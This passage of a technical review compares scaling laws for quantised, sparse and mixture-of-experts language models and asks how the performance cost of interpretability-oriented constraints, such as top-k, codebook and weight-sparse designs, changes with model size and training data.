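Here P is the number of bits, and each part of the model has its own fitted n and γ. (The paper's main formula leaves out n for simplicity.) At 4 bits, the three factors are 0.70, 0.33 and 0.83. Their product is 0.19, so a 4-bit model with a billion parameters should perform like an ordinary one with 190 million. At 8 bits the product is 0.83. Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 or 8 bits gives the lowest loss for any compute budget.

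Under this law, as with weight sparsity, the gap shrinks as models grow and stays the same with more data. The size of the penalty depends heavily on the method. In Frantar and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models with 4-bit weights and activations performed like full-precision models 75 per cent of their size. Kumar and colleagues' factors for 4-bit weights and activations give 23 per cent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, found that more data does widen the gap. They ran 268 experiments and fitted the gap for 4-bit models directly:

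gap = 0.158 · D^0.0745 · (log₂ G)^0.778 / N^0.219

G is the number of values that share one scaling factor. For a model with 595 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens with G = 128, the formula gives a gap of 0.057 nats. Ten times as many tokens would raise the gap by 19 per cent, while ten times as many parameters would lower it by 40 per cent. Doubling the tokens would raise the gap by only 5 per cent, which Frantar and colleagues could easily have missed when they doubled the data and found no effect.

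Larger training runs usually have more parameters and more tokens. When both increase tenfold, the loss gap between the bottlenecked and dense models falls from 0.057 to 0.041 nats. The dense model's reducible loss falls proportionally more, from about 0.81 to 0.41 nats, so the compute multiplier rises from about 1.6 to 1.9 even though the gap shrinks. These multipliers don't count the time that 4-bit arithmetic saves.

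Chen and colleagues also rounded the weights and the activations separately. As model size increased, the gap from rounded weights shrank faster than the gap from rounded activations. With ten times the data, however, the gap grew by 43 per cent for rounded weights and 12 per cent for rounded activations. If interpretability constraints behave similarly, long training runs would widen the gap more for weight-sparse models than for top-k models, but nobody has tested this.

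### A part of the gap that doesn't shrink

If low precision only reduces the effective size of a model, a large enough model can make up for it. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that it also causes errors that neither size nor data removes. Their law is

L = (A(ρ_N N)^(−α) + B(ρ_D D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters through ρ_N, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective number of tokens through ρ_D. The terms ε_f and ε_b are the permanent errors from the two passes.

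A single weight illustrates the forward error. Its ideal value is 1/4, but the network rounds it to a whole number. The loss is the squared distance from 1/4, so the best allowed value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training uses the straight-through estimator, which updates a hidden, unrounded copy of the weight with the gradient at the rounded value. When the rounded value is 0, the update raises the copy, and when it is 1, the update lowers the copy three times as much. The copy hovers around the rounding threshold of 1/2, and the rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0. The average loss stays at 3/16, three times the best possible, however long training continues. Codebook models also depend on the straight-through estimator, so they could have a similar permanent error.

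The evidence from real models is good but covers a narrow range. Kim and colleagues trained 375 models with 280 to 910 million parameters. Leaving out the forward error made their predictions for larger models and longer runs about three times as inaccurate. But over such a small range of sizes, a permanent error is hard to distinguish from one that shrinks very slowly. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also fits a floor of 0.43 · 2^(−1.41B) for B bits, or about 0.009 nats at 4 bits and 0.16 at 1 bit.

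Even a small floor on the cost would eventually keep constrained models from matching dense ones, however large they were. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it stays the same. If 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 16-bit, and 8-bit 1.8 times as fast, the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits when the budget reaches around 10²⁰ operations.

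Studies of small models can't establish how the cost changes in larger ones. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) found that the gap between 6-bit and unrounded models fell from 0.0033 to 0.0018 bits per byte of text between 15 and 100 million parameters. Its straight-line fit against the logarithm of size also predicted the gap at five other sizes, up to 350 million. But the line reaches zero at about 700 million parameters, beyond which it implies that rounding improves the model, so the trend must flatten somewhere.

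### Activation sparsity and mixtures of experts

The main scaling law for activation sparsity is still the one Wang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the performance gap between sparse and dense models shrinks slowly as models grow. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the law doesn't cover the effect of training data. Its sparsity term is B + C · exp(β/(1 − S)), where S is the share of activations set to zero. At 40 per cent sparsity, 1/(1 − S) is 1.7, but in the Sparse Transformer, where eight of 8,192 neurons are active, it is about 1,000, which is too large for the exponential to give a useful estimate.

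Later work has tested larger models but has not fitted a new scaling law. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) trained models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and about 84 per cent sparsity in the feed-forward layers. Their loss stayed close to that of the dense models, but the runs used limited data and stopped well before convergence. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues found in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) that larger models tolerate more activation sparsity, but they removed activations from finished models rather than training with the constraint.

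Mixtures of experts usually outperform dense models with the same number of active parameters, but they need enough compute to do so. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures with 10 to 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models when both trained for the standard compute-optimal number of tokens. The mixtures did better with 5 to 20 times as much data, and also at 50 million active parameters. More tokens therefore help mixtures, whereas they hurt 4-bit models in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

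*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a 2025 law by Abnar and colleagues as adding two terms to the scaling law for dense models. If S is the share of inactive experts, the terms are c/(1 − S)^λ, which doesn't depend on model size or data, and d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ), which shrinks as model size N grows. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense models when N counts active parameters, with extra experts mainly changing the constants.

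Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed amount of arithmetic, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the sparsest setting in their range, where 98.5 per cent of the parameters were inactive. The best setting was less sparse once they accounted for how efficiently a real cluster runs each model. For a five-day run on four server nodes, the predicted loss at that setting was 0.031 nats lower than at the sparsest one.

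The table gives the effect of scale on the loss gap in each law or study.

| Source | Constraint | With more parameters | With more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues, 2023 | 50–87.5% of weights zero | Falls | No change |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2024 | Low precision | Falls | No change |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Activation sparsity | Falls | Not tested |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | 20–80% of weights zero | Falls | No change |
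| Frantar and colleagues, 2025 | Sparse weights or low precision | Falls | No change |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 4-bit numbers | Falls | Rises |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 4- and 8-bit numbers | Falls to a floor | Falls to a floor |
| *Slicing and Dicing*, 2026 | Routing to experts | Falls, then becomes a gain | Falls, then becomes a gain |

### How far these laws apply to readable models

None of these studies measured whether the constraint made a model easier to understand, and often there is no reason it should. For example, a weight rounded to 4 bits is no easier to explain than the original. The researchers chose settings that save time or memory with little loss of quality, but interpretability seems to need much tighter constraints.

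Applying the 2023 law to the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues means extrapolating far outside its range. Under the law, each nonzero weight would be worth about 3.5 dense ones when one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 3.6 when one in 1,000 is. This gives compute multipliers of roughly 30 and 280, somewhat lower than Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000. The true multipliers are probably higher, because Frantar and colleagues found that performance sometimes got slightly worse at very high sparsity, such as one nonzero weight in 64.

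The average-parameter rule greatly underestimates the multiplier here. Because the sparsest models start out dense, they average about 25 per cent of their weights over training, which would imply a multiplier of only 4. The rule works well at 50 per cent sparsity but can be wrong by a factor of 25 or more at the sparsity levels that produce small circuits.

### The interpretability results side by side

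In the table, "unclear" means that the researchers tested too few sizes, or published too few figures, to show a trend.

| Design | What it constrains | Largest model | Matched on | Gap or multiplier | Direction with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | MLP activations, softly | 50 billion parameters | Size and tokens | About 0.01 nats or less | Flat |
| Codebook features | Attention or MLP outputs | 410 million parameters | Same model and finetuning data | 0 to 0.62 nats | Unclear |
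| Transformer Programs | Every internal variable | Small task models | Task | From none to over 50 points of accuracy | Worse with longer inputs; model size unclear |
| Top-k language models (Takahashi and colleagues) | Hidden state between layers | 24 layers, width 2,048 | Width, depth and tokens | 0.09 to 0.24 nats | Grows with depth, shrinks slightly with width |
| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | MLP neurons | 5 layers, width 256 | Loss | 8 times as many MLP neurons | Unclear |
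| ParityTransformer | MLP inputs | 1.3 billion parameters | Loss | 8 to 14 times the compute | Unclear |
| Weight-sparse transformers | All weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Comparable performance | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Unclear |
| Tiny linear experts | Routing to single neurons | 4 billion parameters | Training compute | Lower loss than dense | Ahead at all four budgets |
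| Monet | Routing to shared experts | 4.1 billion parameters | Approximate size and tokens | 0.6 to 1.7 points of accuracy | No consistent trend |
| MoE-X | Routing and active neurons | 555 million active parameters | Active parameters, against an ordinary mixture | 0 to 0.03 nats | Unclear |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | Where each expert writes | One size | Approximate arithmetic, against an ordinary mixture | About 0.2 nats | Unclear |
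| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | Last hidden state, with a residual | 8 billion parameters, but no baseline at that size | Training compute | Gap unpublished; 4% more arithmetic | Probably narrowing |

Seven of the twelve designs therefore don't show how the cost changes with model size. All versions of the Sparse Transformer have the same depth and residual width. The two language models with codebooks differ in depth, data and training, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models of many widths, but they give one range for the compute multiplier, not a figure for each size.

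### Why the gap shrinks in some designs and grows in others

Much of the difference between designs depends on whether a layer can pass on more information as the model grows, whether the model stacks many constrained layers, and whether a dense path bypasses them.

Most efficiency constraints limit a model to a fraction of its weights or bits, so the amount of information they allow grows with model size. Doubling the total weights in a model with 75 per cent zeros doubles the nonzero weights, and doubling the weights in a 4-bit model doubles the bits it stores. This is probably why sparsity and low precision act like a constant reduction in size. Interpretability constraints often fix the number of active units or connections instead, because a person can only read so many.

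Widening a top-k layer adds much less capacity if k stays fixed than if k grows with the width. Choosing 64 active units out of 1,024 conveys about 341 bits. If the width doubles and k stays at 64, the choice conveys about 407 bits, or 19 per cent more. If k doubles too, it conveys about 686 bits, and the layer can pass on twice as many activation values. With a fixed k, wider models should therefore eventually fall further behind their baselines. That hasn't happened yet in the top-k language models, perhaps because the limit of 64 units caused only a small part of the gap between them and their baselines.

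Weight-sparse models have a similar difficulty if each neuron must keep the same number of connections as the model grows. Making the model ten times as wide could cut the share of nonzero weights from 1 to 0.1 per cent, which would raise the compute multiplier from about 30 to 280 under the 2023 law. Keeping the share fixed would leave the multiplier unchanged, but each neuron would have ten times as many connections to trace.

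A model with a bottleneck in every layer can lose information at every layer. This may partly explain why the gap in the top-k language models grew with depth, although their two dense final layers complicate the comparison.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the number of constrained layers more directly by using 4-bit numbers in some transformer blocks and 8-bit numbers in the rest. When half of the blocks used 4 bits in the forward pass, the model had 47 to 50 per cent of the full gap, depending on which blocks they were, so each constrained block added about the same amount. The choice of blocks mattered much more in the backward pass, where the model had 33 per cent of the gap when the first and last blocks kept 8 bits and 71 per cent when the middle ones did. Designers of top-k or codebook models could run the same experiment to find which layers they can constrain with the least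 loss of performance.

Stacking bottlenecks across layers doesn't always hurt performance. Mixtures of experts constrain the routing in many layers and still beat dense models, because each selected expert is large and dense. Steerling-8B has a single concept module regardless of the network's depth, so its performance loss shouldn't grow as layers are added.

In low-precision models, a related case, keeping some higher-precision branches may reduce the performance cost as models grow. *pQuant* (2026) combines very low-precision weights with a few 8-bit branches. Its gap to a 16-bit model narrowed with size and had nearly closed at 1.3 billion parameters. The gap persisted for BitNet, which uses 1-bit or roughly 2-bit weights and has no such branches. The branches also add stored parameters, so they may help for reasons other than precision.

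In the readable models, too, whether the cost grows seems to depend on whether information can bypass the bottleneck. The cost doesn't seem to grow with scale in softmax linear units and Steerling-8B, where information can get past the constraint. It grows with depth in the top-k language models, where nothing can bypass the bottleneck until the last two layers. A dense path is the easiest way to keep the cost from growing, but it also carries computation that the readable units don't explain.

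These three explanations are hard to separate because the designs differ in all three respects at once. Steerling-8B has a single constrained layer and a dense path, while the top-k language models have a fixed k, constraints on multiple layers and almost no path around them. Researchers could test the explanations separately by training top-k models at four or five widths, once with k fixed and once with k proportional to width. They could then repeat the runs with only one constrained layer, and again with a small dense side channel.
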